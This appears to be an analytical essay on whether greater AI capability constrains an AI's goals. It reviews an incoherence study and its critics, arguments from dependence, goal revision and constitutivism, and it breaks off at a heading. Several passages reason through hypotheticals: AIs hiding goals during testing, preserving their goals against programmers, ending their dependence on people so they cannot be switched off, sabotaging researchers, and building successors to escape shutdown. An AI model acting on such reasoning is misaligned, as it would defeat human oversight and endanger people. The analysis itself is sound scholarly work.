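Suppose a person who weighs 70 kg steps on a bathroom scale twice, and it reads 72 kg and then 74 kg. The average reading is 3 kg too high, so the squared bias is 9. Each reading is 1 kg from the average, so the variance is 1. The average squared error is 10, which is the squared bias plus the variance.

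Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as variance divided by total error. The scale's error-incoherence is 10%. A model with a value near zero makes the same mistakes every time, as a system consistently pursuing the wrong goal might, while a model with a value near 100% makes mistakes that are almost all different.

Error-incoherence is a ratio, so it can rise while a model becomes more reliable. The table compares two imaginary models and shows the effect of averaging four independent answers from the better one.

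| | Total error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 25% |
| Better model | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 60% |
| Better model, four answers averaged | 0.055 | 0.04 | 0.015 | 27% |

The better model is more incoherent by this measure, even though its answers vary less. Averaging reduces only the variance, for the same reason that voting removes only errors that differ between attempts.

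The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of models. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, software repairs, and questions about safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. They usually ran each task at least 30 times.

Errors became more incoherent when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models reason for longer on hard problems, so difficulty could explain this. The researchers therefore compared short and long attempts at the same problem. The long attempts had much higher error-incoherence, even though they were about as accurate. Another possible explanation is that some wrong answers can be defended only with a long argument, so long attempts would end in a wider variety of answers whatever model was reasoning.

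Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on easy questions but tended to have higher error-incoherence on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks had lower bias and lower variance, but bias fell faster. The researchers take this to mean that the networks learned the right objective faster than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

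They conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a goal nobody intended. Their summary of the study gives the example of an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They add that an AI could still consistently pursue a badly chosen goal if people had trained it to.

### What the critics say

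*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a forum post, objects that the study relied on the ordinary meaning of "incoherent" to make its results sound important. The post gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. More than 99.9% of the model's error is variance, but it almost never fails, so its "incoherence" would not be reassuring if it had harmful goals. The post adds that a rock would count as perfectly coherent because it always does the same thing.

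In a reply, the researchers' side agreed that the term had caused confusion and that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for alignment. The revised paper uses the term "error-incoherence", and the revised summary describes the relationship with intelligence as inconsistent.

Commenters on the post raised further problems. One pointed out that random behaviour is sometimes optimal. A perfect rock-paper-scissors player varies its moves, and a test with one fixed correct answer would count this as incoherence. Another argued that harder tasks produce more accidental mistakes but shouldn't be expected to make wrong goals more common. The share of random errors would then rise with difficulty even if the model's goals stayed the same.

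The post's author also questions the experiment with small networks. A small network that misses the lowest point can't find it, which is different from being able to find it but aiming for something else. Both would count as bias, so falling bias does not show that a network has acquired the right goal.

One commenter defended the study's relevance by arguing that a powerful planner with the wrong goal would usually know the best way to reach that goal and choose it each time. Its failures should therefore be consistent, so varied failures are some evidence against such a planner. The post's author replied that a deceptive system could look friendly but incoherent while people were testing it. The defence is reasonable for a model that doesn't hide its goal, but the study measured how far models fell short of targets the testers chose. A hidden paperclip maximizer that tried to pass those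 tests would make the same kinds of mistakes as an honest model of equal ability.

Commenters distinguished another kind of coherence, which is how well the parts of a system work together. Hägele and colleagues reported a survey in which people judged more intelligent animals, organizations and AI models to be less coherent, and those people may have been thinking of this kind. One commenter thought Google was probably less coherent now than when it had fewer than ten employees, though it is far more capable.

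A system can therefore be dangerous even if it wastes much of its ability. An agent that has 1,000 units of ability and wastes 80% of them still applies 200 to its goal, four times as many as an agent that has 50 and wastes none.

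## Whether understanding its own dependence makes a system protect others

Coherence puts almost no limit on a system's goals. Morari looks for a limit in the fact that every physical system depends on its surroundings. The idea dates back to at least 1863, when the English writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because they would depend on us as we depend on "the lower animals" (quoted in Lo and Zhao, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, 2026). The comparison is less comforting than Butler intended, because people who depend on hens for eggs keep plenty of them, but often in cages.

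### The argument in its strongest form

Morari's theses form an argument that does not rely on kindness:

1. To control a complex world, a system needs an accurate model of it.
2. The model must include the system and whatever it needs to keep working, or the system will sooner or later choose a plan that destroys its own preconditions.
3. A system that knows what it depends on can calculate that destroying those things would defeat its goals.
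4. A truly intelligent system acts on what it knows.
5. The system can never fully replace its surroundings, so its dependence is permanent.
6. So it will always protect the systems it is part of.

Morari's argument is attractive because it starts from a premise the other side accepts. Bostrom also expects almost any agent to want to survive as a means to its goals. Morari adds that a system cannot preserve itself while destroying what it depends on, and that it could no more ignore its surroundings than a master architect could ignore the loads on a building.

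The first two steps are sound enough for this purpose, but the third has a problem. An agent needs to know about whatever affects its goal, and a power cut would affect almost any goal a machine could have. For example, a machine that didn't know it ran on electricity might melt down its own cables for the copper.

### The power station

Suppose an AI that wants only paperclips gets its electricity from a power station with 200 workers. If it understands that it depends on them, it will leave them alone, and it may warn them of a fire. At present it would have the same reason to protect a great many other people. AI Impacts points out that power stations need a constant supply of new parts, and that AI chips last only about five to seven years. Making new chips requires one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, and much of the necessary knowledge exists only in engineers' heads.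 An AI that killed everyone today would therefore probably destroy itself too.

But the AI needs the workers' labour, not their happiness. If threats kept them at work more cheaply than wages, it would have a reason to threaten them. It would have no reason to protect a retired couple next door unless harming them would disrupt the station.

The AI also has a reason to stop depending on the workers, since they could go on strike or cut off its power. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) argues that an AI with a strong goal of preserving itself might find it rational to end its dependence on people so that they could no longer turn it off.

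Suppose the AI can build a second station run by robots, but there is only enough fuel for one. It can make 100 million paperclips with the old station, or 120 million with the new one because it would no longer have to share the electricity with a town. If the new station fails, the AI makes none.

| Chance that the new station works | Expected paperclips if the AI switches | Better choice for the AI |
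|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 million | Keep the old station |
| 83.3% | 100 million | Either |
| 99% | About 119 million | Switch |

The AI understands its dependence equally well in every row. That understanding gives it a reason to protect the workers before it has tested the new station, but a reason to take their fuel once the tests have gone well. A more accurate self-model would help it judge when to switch. An overconfident AI might switch too early, which would be bad for both the town and the AI.

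An AI that no longer needs people does not automatically have a reason to harm them. If fuel were plentiful, the AI might keep the old station as a spare. The danger comes from competition for resources. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) cites the economics writer Noah Smith, who thinks people may keep well-paid jobs even if AI is better at everything. Smith makes an exception for a world where energy can be turned into more computing power, because starving people to make more AI could then be profitable. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* (If Anyone Builds It) argues more generally that an AI would keep people only if they were the best means to one of its goals, and that they almost never would be.

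### Partial dependence

People can end up worse off well before an AI becomes fully independent. In Mohseni's model, people and an AI with no concern for them divide a fixed stock of resources. If AI makes resources five times as productive when people use them, people need a fifth of the stock to be as well off as they were before AI.

Suppose people need a fifth of the resources to stay as well off as before. If the AI could produce only 70% as much without their help, it could give them that fifth, keep 80%, and still come out ahead. If it could produce 90% as much without them, it would gain from their help only if it gave up less than 10%, which is less than half of what they need. The AI would still depend on people in this second case, but no deal could both benefit it and leave them as well off as before.

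People could also protect themselves if they could do the AI enough damage. If it needed nothing from them, they would have to be able to destroy more than a fifth of what it could produce. Mohseni assumes, but does not prove, that both kinds of leverage shrink as AI becomes more capable. They might not if, for example, new tasks for people kept appearing.

Morari's third step also leaves out what happens when many systems depend on the same thing. A fishing fleet can wipe out the fish it lives on even if every captain sees the danger, because each captain keeps the whole profit from an extra catch and bears only a small part of the damage. Lo and Zhao find the same problem in a model of competing AI lineages, families of systems that share technology. A lineage that helps people bears the burden of doing so, while all its rivals benefit when humanity thrives. Helping gives it an advantage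 only if people favour the helpful systems in return.

In the model, people repair AIs after failures that hit many copies at once. Suppose such failures happen in 5% of generations, helping people reduces an AI's normal growth by 10%, and people direct 95% of their repairs to the helpful copies. A lineage then grows fastest in the long run if about 45% of its copies help people.

Now suppose the lineage can also invest in repairing itself. Helping people gains it (0.95 − 0.05)/0.10 = 9 units of repair for each unit of growth it gives up. If self-repair yields 8.9 units for the same unit of growth, the lineage does best to go on helping people as before, but if a small improvement in technology raises that yield to 9.1, it does best to stop helping entirely.

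These lineages change by natural selection and need not understand anything, but an AI that calculated its own advantage would face the same choice. If AIs cannot repair themselves at all, however, a decline in the human population weakens them too, and under Lo and Zhao's assumptions they never drive people to extinction. This guarantee is much weaker than the one Morari wants, since people could survive in small numbers and poor conditions.

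### Unpredictable surroundings

Morari would reply to the power station example that the AI can never replace everything, because weather, turbulence, ecosystems and evolution are unpredictable and affect everything else. A system that took over one of these processes would still have to observe what the process did.

A machine will always depend on something outside itself, such as a source of energy, but it may not always depend on people or other living things. Solar panels in a desert work whether or not there are forests elsewhere. The panels depend on the sun, but their owner has no reason to protect it, because they pose no danger to it.

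A system can also control a process without predicting it in detail. Nobody can calculate the path of all the steam in a boiler, but operators can keep the pressure within safe limits. Unpredictability may even be a reason to replace something. A farmer might replace an open field with a greenhouse because the weather is unreliable, and an AI might replace workers with robots because it cannot predict when they will strike.

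Unpredictability supports caution. If nobody can foresee what would happen without the insects around the power station, a careful system will leave them alone until it knows it can manage without them. But this is again a reason to wait, and the system could learn more by first removing the insects from a small area. Morari acknowledges that it still needs a formal argument that unpredictable processes are common enough to stop a system from absorbing only the parts of the world it wants.

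Morari also suggests a deeper reply and leaves the details to future work. If a system understood the world well enough, the boundary between itself and its surroundings would be only a convenient distinction, so it would make no sense to ask whether it valued its surroundings for their own sake. But regarding something as part of oneself doesn't guarantee protecting it, since people regard the appendix as part of themselves and still sometimes have it removed.

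### Conflicts among subgoals

A system that divides a large problem into parts has to ignore some of the connections between them, and the ignored connections later cause conflicts. In Morari's example, a company that wants more profit tells one department to cut costs and another to improve quality, and the two departments interfere with each other. Morari argues that because of such conflicts, a system can't have a single goal and needs something like ethics.

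Such conflicts are probably unavoidable, but a system can settle them by working out what serves its final goal. Suppose a paperclip factory has 100 tonnes of steel, and each tonne makes a million paperclips. The production department requests all of it. The maintenance department requests 10 tonnes for spare parts, which would let the factory process an extra 40 tonnes next month. The machine in charge gives maintenance the steel, because this loses 10 million paperclips now but gains 40 million later. It doesn't need to consider anyone's interests to decide this, but it does need a single final goal, because otherwise it would have no common measure for the two requests.

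Ethics involves weighing competing claims, but the maintenance department has no claim of its own. The machine could abolish the department without wronging anyone, whereas eliminating the factory's neighbours would wrong them. If the departments were separate agents with their own goals, the machine might need fair rules to keep them cooperating. Even then, the rules need not protect outsiders, just as pirates can share loot fairly among themselves while robbing other people.

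### What "integration" means

Morari's fourth step treats any gap between knowledge and action as a lack of integration, and therefore a lack of intelligence. The example is a smoker who knows that smoking kills. Her knowledge is in one part of her mind, and an addiction in another part controls what she does.

The smoker fails by her own standard, because she wants to live. A paperclip maximizer that knows its factory will poison a town may be using that knowledge consistently with its goal, for instance to prepare for lawsuits. Calling its knowledge and actions badly integrated assumes that the harm itself should count against the plan, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

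Morari challenges opponents to explain how anyone could build a machine that reshapes the world without integrated cognition. Opponents can agree that the machine needs integrated cognition and still deny that it must care about anything but paperclips.

Morari comes close to describing such a mind with the example of a sociopathic chief executive, who understands other people very well but uses that understanding only for personal gain. Morari argues that this narrowness limits the executive's power because employees leave, partners defect and regulators step in, as happened at Enron, WeWork and Theranos. But three failures don't show how often ruthless leaders succeed, and the argument assumes the executive needs all these people. An executive who could replace the staff with robots would have less reason to worry about them leaving.

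### Whether a system must value its own accuracy

Another argument also starts from the fact that a system is part of the world it models, but it doesn't involve dependence on others. According to this argument, a machine acting in the physical world has to pursue two aims at once, with one part trying to make the machine's model match the world and another searching for actions that make the world match its goal.

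The search and the model can each interfere with the other. The search could find that the easiest way to reach the goal is to tamper with the model, so that it shows a warehouse full of paperclips when the warehouse is empty. The model could also make false predictions that lead the search to choose actions that make them come true. According to this argument, the machine's goals must include keeping its model accurate to prevent tampering, so not every goal would be compatible with high intelligence. A chess program avoids the problem because it is not part of the game it models.

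One reply is that accuracy can be an instrumental goal. A machine with the goal of making paperclips needs to know where the steel is, so it has a reason to keep its model accurate. Whether it also has a reason to tamper depends on what its goal refers to. Tampering would work if the goal were a high reading on its paperclip counter. But a machine whose goal is real paperclips can use its current model to predict that a false reading would produce none, and reject the plan.

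A machine needs a fairly accurate model of the world before it can work out that accuracy would help it, so it can't have first become accurate through that reasoning. Its first model can come from designers or training, just as babies can see without first deciding that sight will be useful. It doesn't follow that the machine or the baby values accuracy for its own sake.

Even if the argument worked, it would rule out very little. A machine with the goals of making paperclips and having an accurate model of the world could be just as dangerous as one with only the paperclip goal. It might be more dangerous in one respect, because a world without people would be easier to predict.

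### A limit on means and timing

Morari's argument does support a narrower conclusion. A system that understands its own dependence has a reason not to destroy people when four conditions hold:

- It has goals that extend into the future.
- People supply something it needs for those goals.
- It has no better way to get that thing, such as from robots.
- Its own conduct affects whether the supply continues.

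These conditions affect how and when a system pursues its final goal, but don't change the goal. AI Impacts notes that a system without long-term goals would have less reason to protect its suppliers, but also less reason to seize control.

The delay could help people. AI Impacts argues that an AI would have to test its replacements for human workers before relying on them, and that people would find it easier to notice an AI running its own chip factories than to notice it lying about its goals. However, an AI might not need the whole supply chain in advance. It could run on existing chips and stored fuel for a while if it was confident it could build the rest before they ran out.

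Forecasts of how long AI will need people differ widely. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* describes a gradual change in which AI first directs human workers, and robots then take over more and more of the physical work. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Lee discuss when AI systems could keep themselves running and multiplying if everyone died. Cotra, an AI researcher, thinks this is more likely than not to be possible within ten years. Lee, a journalist, puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years, and his median estimate is fifty years.

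An AI's dependence on people could stop protecting most of them long before then. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take control of the world while still needing people for some physical work. She guesses that today's AI systems need tens of millions of people to sustain them. If that number fell to a few thousand, an AI could rely on a small group of willing or coerced helpers, and its dependence on them would give it no reason to spare anyone else.

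## Whether a system that corrects errors must question its own goals

An AI that no longer needed people would have no reason to protect them unless its final goal changed. Some philosophers and scientists expect it to change, because a system that keeps looking for mistakes in its beliefs and methods would also look for them in its goals. But mistaken beliefs and methods make a system worse at achieving its goal, whereas having a goal that other people object to does not. These writers therefore have to explain what would lead the system to question the goal itself.

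### Goals as ideas open to criticism

The physicist Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, builds on the philosopher Karl Popper's view that knowledge grows through guesses and criticism:

1. A general intelligence can create new explanations, which it does by guessing and then criticizing its guesses.
2. Nobody can know in advance which ideas a problem will require, so a mind that cannot consider some ideas will sooner or later meet a problem it cannot solve.
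3. Goals are ideas "like any others", and a thinker creates and improves them along the way.
4. So a mind that cannot criticize and change its goals is not generally intelligent.

Deutsch contrasts such a mind with chess programs, which he says have improved since Alan Turing's first design in 1948 only by confining their search more narrowly to moves likely to reach a fixed goal. A general intelligence could learn to win at chess, but it could also decide mid-game to play the most interesting move, or invent a different game. In Conversations with Tyler (2021), an interview podcast, Deutsch applies this to AI safety, arguing that if engineers blocked certain thoughts in an AI, such as how many paperclips it could make today, they would make it far less creative and give it a moral justification for rebelling.

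The second premise is plausible. In Walker's *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, another podcast, Deutsch imagines a machine built in 1900 to find new ways of generating electricity. He argues that it could never have invented nuclear power if it had been unable to think about uranium. The psychologist Steven Pinker accepts that the machine would need access to any kind of knowledge, but asks why it would also need to be free to change its goals. Deutsch answers that it would need values it could change in order to choose between steam, electrochemistry and solar energy. Otherwise, it would get stuck once it had explored everything its original values allowed.

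But steam and solar energy are only means of generating electricity. If the machine expects a year's research on steam to raise output by 5% and a year's research on solar to raise it by 8%, it can switch to solar without changing its final goal. Criticism needs a standard, and the machine's existing goal can supply one. The machine can even criticize its own way of thinking. If it notices that it gives up on strange ideas too early, it has a reason to be more patient, because that would lead to more electricity.

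Deutsch also draws on prehistory, when for hundreds of thousands of years people had brains capable of innovation, yet almost nothing changed within a lifetime. He thinks their cultures trained them to dread any new behaviour, and concludes that forcing creativity in a single direction makes people worse at overcoming unforeseen difficulties. But if he is right about these cultures, they also suppressed better tools and ways of finding food, which would have served goals people already had. So the example is evidence that suppressing new ideas in general does harm, but not that a mind free to consider any idea would stagnate if it kept the same final goal.

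The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean community certified in November 2026 also challenges Deutsch's view. Claude helped find the proof, which took great creativity, but it did not have to invent a goal because the problem dated from 1859. Deutsch could reply that a mathematician worked with Claude and may have supplied the criticism it lacked. He has also said that human thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations", according to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*. He would accept an AI as generally intelligent if it solved the physics problem of quantum gravity and could explain why it had picked that problem.

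This makes the conclusion partly a matter of definition. When Pinker asks why a powerful machine couldn't have goals that make it content to serve people forever, Deutsch replies, "I wouldn't call it general." Others may define "general" differently, and a machine that solved every problem it met in making paperclips would be dangerous whether or not people called it general.

Deutsch's account fits a mind with several goals better. A woman who wants both to be honest and to spare her friend's feelings can use each goal to criticize the other, and may end up with a new view of friendship. This shows that a capable mind can revise its goals through criticism, but not that every capable mind must. Deutsch also does not claim that the revised goals would always be good. He writes that artificial general intelligences could be as dangerous as humans, and he hopes to prevent that danger by giving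 them full rights and raising them as members of an open society.

### General and instrumental intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, use a related idea against the standard argument that AI could wipe out humanity. That argument combines the claim that superintelligent AI would be beyond human control with the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon object as follows:

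1. To escape human control, an AI would need general intelligence like a human's, only much more of it.
2. General intelligence includes the ability to reflect on goals and revise them.
3. The orthogonality thesis is true only of instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal.
4. So the standard argument uses "intelligence" in two senses, and its conclusion does not follow.

To support the first premise, Müller and Cannon point out that a chess program has no information about anything beyond the board. To endanger anyone, it would have to reason about the world outside the game and work out, for instance, that it can't win if someone turns it off. They then imagine a far better version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. People who worry about such a machine expect it to consider robbing a bank to bribe its opponent, or killing everyone to improve its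 chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it would never also consider that it is responsible for its actions, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. They think it is arbitrary to assume that its reasoning would extend to such plans but not to these questions.

They consider four reasons a more intelligent machine might keep acting on its original goals. It might be unable to reflect on them, it might be able to but never do so, it might reflect without ever revising them, or it might revise them without acting on the new ones. They reply that people sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly, so anyone who thinks a more intelligent machine would not has to explain why.

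The mathematician Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal but would rarely revise it. Suppose a paperclip maximizer considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. It would still judge "better" by the number of paperclips, because it has not yet changed its goal. Keeping that goal will usually lead to more paperclips, so even careful reflection would rarely give the machine a reason to change it.

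Häggström also distinguishes being able to consider a statement from being able to accept it. A more intelligent machine would be less likely to accept that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. Whether it accepts that killing everyone is bad, even if doing so makes no difference to how many games of Go it wins, depends on what "bad" means. If "bad" means "leading to fewer wins", the statement is false, and an intelligent machine will reject it. If "bad" means "against the Ten Commandments", the machine can accept the statement and still not care about it.

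This answers the objection that the limit is arbitrary. The machine considers a wider range of facts when doing so helps it win, and it can understand its opponent's rights without giving them any weight. Müller and Cannon compare instrumental intelligence to a foot soldier who follows orders, and general intelligence to a general who keeps redefining the problem and may give up a battle to win the war. But winning the war is still her goal, and she could be brilliant at pursuing it without ever asking whether the war was just.

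Part of Häggström's defence is circular, however. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a superintelligent machine couldn't rise above its narrow goal and see that another was worthier. Häggström answered that if it did, its goal had always been to maximize paperclips only until it found something worthier. On this view, nothing a machine did would count as abandoning its final goal for a worthier one. Häggström admits that the answer assumes stable final goals are possible, which is part of what the two sides disagree about.

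His reply also works best for a machine with one clear goal. He attributes people's changes of goal partly to confusion about what they want, and trained AI systems may be similarly confused. The shopping model that Atkinson and colleagues studied misdescribed the preferences it acted on. A system like that may have no clear standard to apply to its own goals, so reflection could change them. But Müller and Cannon don't show that the new goals would be better for people.

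### Norms built into action

If an agent judges its goals by the goals it already has, an opponent of the orthogonality thesis needs a standard that every agent must accept. Some philosophers think that acting at all commits an agent to certain norms. Enoch (2011), in *Shmagency revisited*, calls this view constitutivism and credits its popularity mainly to Christine Korsgaard and David Velleman. Korsgaard holds that to act is to make oneself into a unified agent, while Velleman holds that acting involves trying to make sense of oneself.

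Applied to AI, an ambitious version of constitutivism would go like this:

1. Action has built-in standards, and anyone who acts is committed to them, much as anyone who plays chess is committed to its rules.
2. These standards imply moral requirements, such as respect for others.
3. A machine that pursues goals is acting.
4. So the machine is committed to respecting others.

The best-known objection comes from *Agency, shmagency* (Enoch 2006). Enoch asks why anyone should care about being an agent in the sense that requires meeting certain standards, even if action has those standards built in. He imagines a "shmagent", which is as much like an agent as possible but lacks whatever commits agents to these standards. If someone tells the shmagent that it isn't really acting, it can reply that it is happy not to be. Similarly, someone who moves a rook diagonally isn't playing chess, but may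 prefer the game they are playing.

Some constitutivists reply that nobody can decide from outside agency whether to become an agent, because deciding is already something agents do. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues instead that the nature of agency can give agents reasons to act even if nobody has a reason to be an agent. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) argues that philosophers on both sides have misunderstood where agency's norm gets its authority, and so have overestimated the objection.

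These replies may all be right, but they don't let us predict what a machine will do. They concern whether an agent has a reason to respect others, and agents often ignore their reasons. A thief may have a good reason not to steal and steal anyway. To make that prediction, a constitutivist would have to show that the machine could not pursue its goals effectively while ignoring the standards. That is plausible for Korsgaard's standard of unity, since a machine whose parts worked against each other would waste effort. But the machine could be unified around making paperclips. And even if only a shmagent could ignore respect for others, a shmagent that covered the planet with factories would be just as dangerous as an agent that did the same.

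### Goals that depend on beliefs

In *Fully Autonomous AI*, Totschnig (2020) argues that an AI could become autonomous in Immanuel Kant's sense, meaning that it would decide for itself which goals or principles to follow. This is a stronger sense than the one engineers use when they call a machine autonomous because it can work without human guidance. Totschnig argues that an AI could become autonomous in Kant's sense if it developed a general understanding of the world and itself, because its goals would depend on its beliefs.

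One reason is that a system has to interpret its goal, and its interpretation may change as it learns. Totschnig cites Petersen's 2017 question of whether the objects a paperclip maximizer makes are still paperclips once it has used up all the paper and all the people. If the machine decides they aren't, it has a reason not to convert everything into such objects. This might save some people, but the machine could also satisfy its new interpretation by keeping a small staff to clip papers together all day. Totschnig thinks nobody could predict how a superhuman mind would interpret its goal, so there is no guarantee that its interpretation would be good for people.

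Totschnig's other reason is that a system's beliefs also determine whether it considers a goal valid. This is true of some goals. A pilgrim who stops believing in God will probably stop walking to the shrine. But she was walking there because she believed it would please God, so the pilgrimage was a means to another goal. A machine that counts grains of sand as an end in itself does not rely on any such belief. It is hard to see what the machine could learn that would make it stop, unless there are facts about what is worth doing.

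### Discovering moral truths and acting on them

Moral realists think there are such facts. The argument from moral realism to better AI goals needs two further premises, one about discovering moral truths and one about being moved by them:

1. Some things are right or wrong whatever anyone wants.
2. A good enough reasoner would discover these truths.
3. Knowing them would move the reasoner to act on them, strongly enough to override its other goals.
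4. So a good enough reasoner would abandon an immoral goal.

Häggström calls the first three premises the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and notes that philosophers dispute all of them. Either the second or the third can fail while the other holds. A machine might discover moral truths but not be motivated by them. It could then treat "murder is wrong" much as it treats "murder is illegal", as a fact that helps it predict how people will react. Or moral truths might be able to motivate the machine, but if it never discovered them, it would go on making paperclips without realizing that this was wrong.

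A realist can defend the premise about discovery by comparing morality with mathematics. A machine able to take over the world would have to be good at finding abstract truths, so it would be odd if it missed only the moral ones. But moral mistakes need not cause the contradictions or failed predictions that mathematical mistakes tend to cause.

Bostrom discusses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on Wednesday. He knows how much it will hurt, and when Tuesday comes he will mind it as much as anyone. Parfit considers this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but points out that the man could still be extremely good at planning.

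None of this man's predictions has to fail, so a system with the same indifference could correct every failed prediction and still remain indifferent. A realist may say that a good reasoner doesn't need a failed prediction to see that the indifference is arbitrary. That may be true, but nobody has shown that a system needs this kind of insight to be competent.

The premise about motivation raises an older dispute. David Hume thought that belief cannot move anyone to act without some desire. Kant held that greater rationality brings both better moral insight and a stronger motive to act on it. Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis does not depend on Hume being right. Moral beliefs might influence a machine, but a strong enough desire for paperclips could outweigh them. A very alien machine might also have nothing that works like human beliefs and desires. People, at least, do not always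 act on their moral knowledge, as when someone knows he ought to visit his sick aunt but stays at home.

Müller and Cannon object that it is not obvious that a superintelligence could have moral insight without moral motivation, and that anyone who assumes this should defend it. This is a fair criticism of anyone who claims to know that AI will have the insight without the motivation, but someone warning about risk only has to show that it might.

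The argument needs all its premises to be true, so moderate doubts about each one greatly reduce confidence in the conclusion. Suppose someone is 80% confident that there are moral truths, 70% confident that a superintelligence would discover them if they exist, and 50% confident that these truths would then override its other goals. The chance that all three hold is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5, or 28%.

Even if they all hold, the result could be terrible for people. Häggström cites a case from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which the moral truth is that only pleasure and suffering matter. A machine moved by this truth would have strong reasons to turn all the matter it could reach, including people, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the rest of the accessible universe is devoted to pleasure, but a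 machine that strictly followed the moral truth would not make this compromise. Müller and Cannon themselves think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best.

### Why a system might protect its goals

A system that understands itself could also be less likely to change its goals. Bostrom credits the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro with pioneering work in 2008 on the tendencies that advanced AI systems would have unless someone counteracted them. Häggström cites Omohundro's work as one source for the idea that these tendencies include protecting the final goal.

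An agent is more likely to achieve its present goal if it still has that goal in the future. Suppose a paperclip maximizer expects to make a billion paperclips if it keeps its goal, but only a million if it adopts the goal of protecting wildlife. It judges both options by its present goal, so it keeps that goal. A better understanding of itself would make it less likely to change its goal by mistake. If a programmer or a damaged memory chip began to alter the goal, the machine would have a reason to detect and reverse the change, and it could use its error correction to do so.

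Bostrom expects an agent to change its final goal deliberately in some situations:

- **Trust.** Others will make deals with the agent only if they can see that it values keeping its promises for their own sake.
- **Pressure.** Others care what the agent's goals are, and it has a reason to satisfy or frustrate them.
- **Goals about goals.** The agent wants to become a certain kind of agent, such as a compassionate one.
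- **Cost.** Part of the goal takes a lot of memory or computation and will almost never affect a decision.

Häggström gives an extreme example of pressure, in which a more powerful AI that wants to preserve ecosystems captures a paperclip maximizer and reads its goal. The captor threatens to destroy the maximizer and every paperclip it finds unless the maximizer adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximizer does so, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips, as big as Sweden's Mount Kebnekaise. The maximizer accepts because this leads to more paperclips. Häggström notes that under some theories of rational choice it should refuse, partly because others have less reason to threaten an agent known to refuse threats.

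The maximizer changes its goal because its old goal gives it a reason to. The change is real, because its captor can read its goal and would notice a pretence. People could in principle use the same method to give a machine better goals, but they would have to read its goals and offer it something or threaten it. They may be able to do neither with a machine much more capable than they are.

A system must also know its goal to protect it deliberately. Bostrom observes that people often let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what they are. Current language models may be in a similar position, since they describe their own tendencies badly. Self-examination might therefore change the goals of a system whose goals are unclear, but lead a system with a clear goal to protect it more firmly.

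### Whether an AI would decline to improve itself

Writers on AI risk usually assume that an AI able to improve itself would do so, since greater ability helps with almost any goal. Salib (2024) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that an AI that cares about its goals would often refuse, because a more capable successor could have different ones. The successor would then threaten the original AI for the same reasons that advanced AI may threaten people.

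Training the successor the same way as the original would not solve the problem. Suppose a company rewards an AI for making paperclips. The AI makes them by bending wire, and comes to value bending for its own sake. It then trains a more capable successor with the same rewards. The successor discovers that casting paperclips from molten metal is more efficient, and comes to value casting. The company gets more paperclips, but the first AI has created a powerful rival for the metal it wanted to bend.

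Salib cites an experiment in which an AI learned a goal that its designers had not intended. Researchers rewarded it for using keys to open chests, in an environment that always had more chests than keys. They then moved it to an environment with twice as many keys as chests. It collected every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. It had apparently learned to value collecting keys at least as much as opening chests.

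An AI could avoid retraining by making exact copies of itself. But if it wants to bend the metal itself, each copy would compete with it for metal. Running on faster hardware would be less risky, though Salib thinks it might require building a chip factory, which people would be more likely to notice.

Whether an AI holds back depends on when it becomes able to do three things: improve itself, recognize the danger in doing so, and make sure its successor shares its goals. If it can pass on its goals before it can improve itself, it has no reason to wait. Salib thinks recognizing the danger is the easiest of the three and passing on goals the hardest. He therefore expects an AI to reach roughly human ability and then stop improving itself until it has worked out how to control its successor's goals.

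Salib predicts that AI progress would level off at about human ability if it were up to AI systems. Competition could still push them to improve, as it pushes AI companies now, but he thinks AI systems might find it easier to cooperate because they could read one another's code. They might even sabotage human researchers to stop them from building something more powerful.

The argument assumes that an AI will recognize the danger to its own goals. Salib points out that GPT-4 could already explain why one AI might threaten another. But an AI needs less self-knowledge to explain this threat than to recognize it in its own case. Blandfort and Pawar found that models know a good deal about AI assistants in general but little about themselves. An AI that does not know its own goals cannot tell whether its successor shares them.

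An AI that does recognize the danger may still take the risk. Suppose it expects to make 10 million paperclips as it is. An improved successor would make a billion if it shared the goal and none if it didn't. If the AI cares about the total number of paperclips, whoever makes them, it should build the successor as long as the chance of a shared goal is above 1%. If people plan to shut the AI down after it has made only a million, a chance above 0.1% is enough. The prospect of being shut down could therefore lead an AI to build a successor it would otherwise have considered too dangerous.

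## Which goals capability excludes or makes less likely

An AI that builds a more capable successor may try to pass on its goal unchanged, but some goals are less compatible with greater capability than others. A few goals would stop a system from becoming or staying capable. A capable system could have many others, but better knowledge would undermine them or training would rarely produce them.

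### Goals that defeat capability

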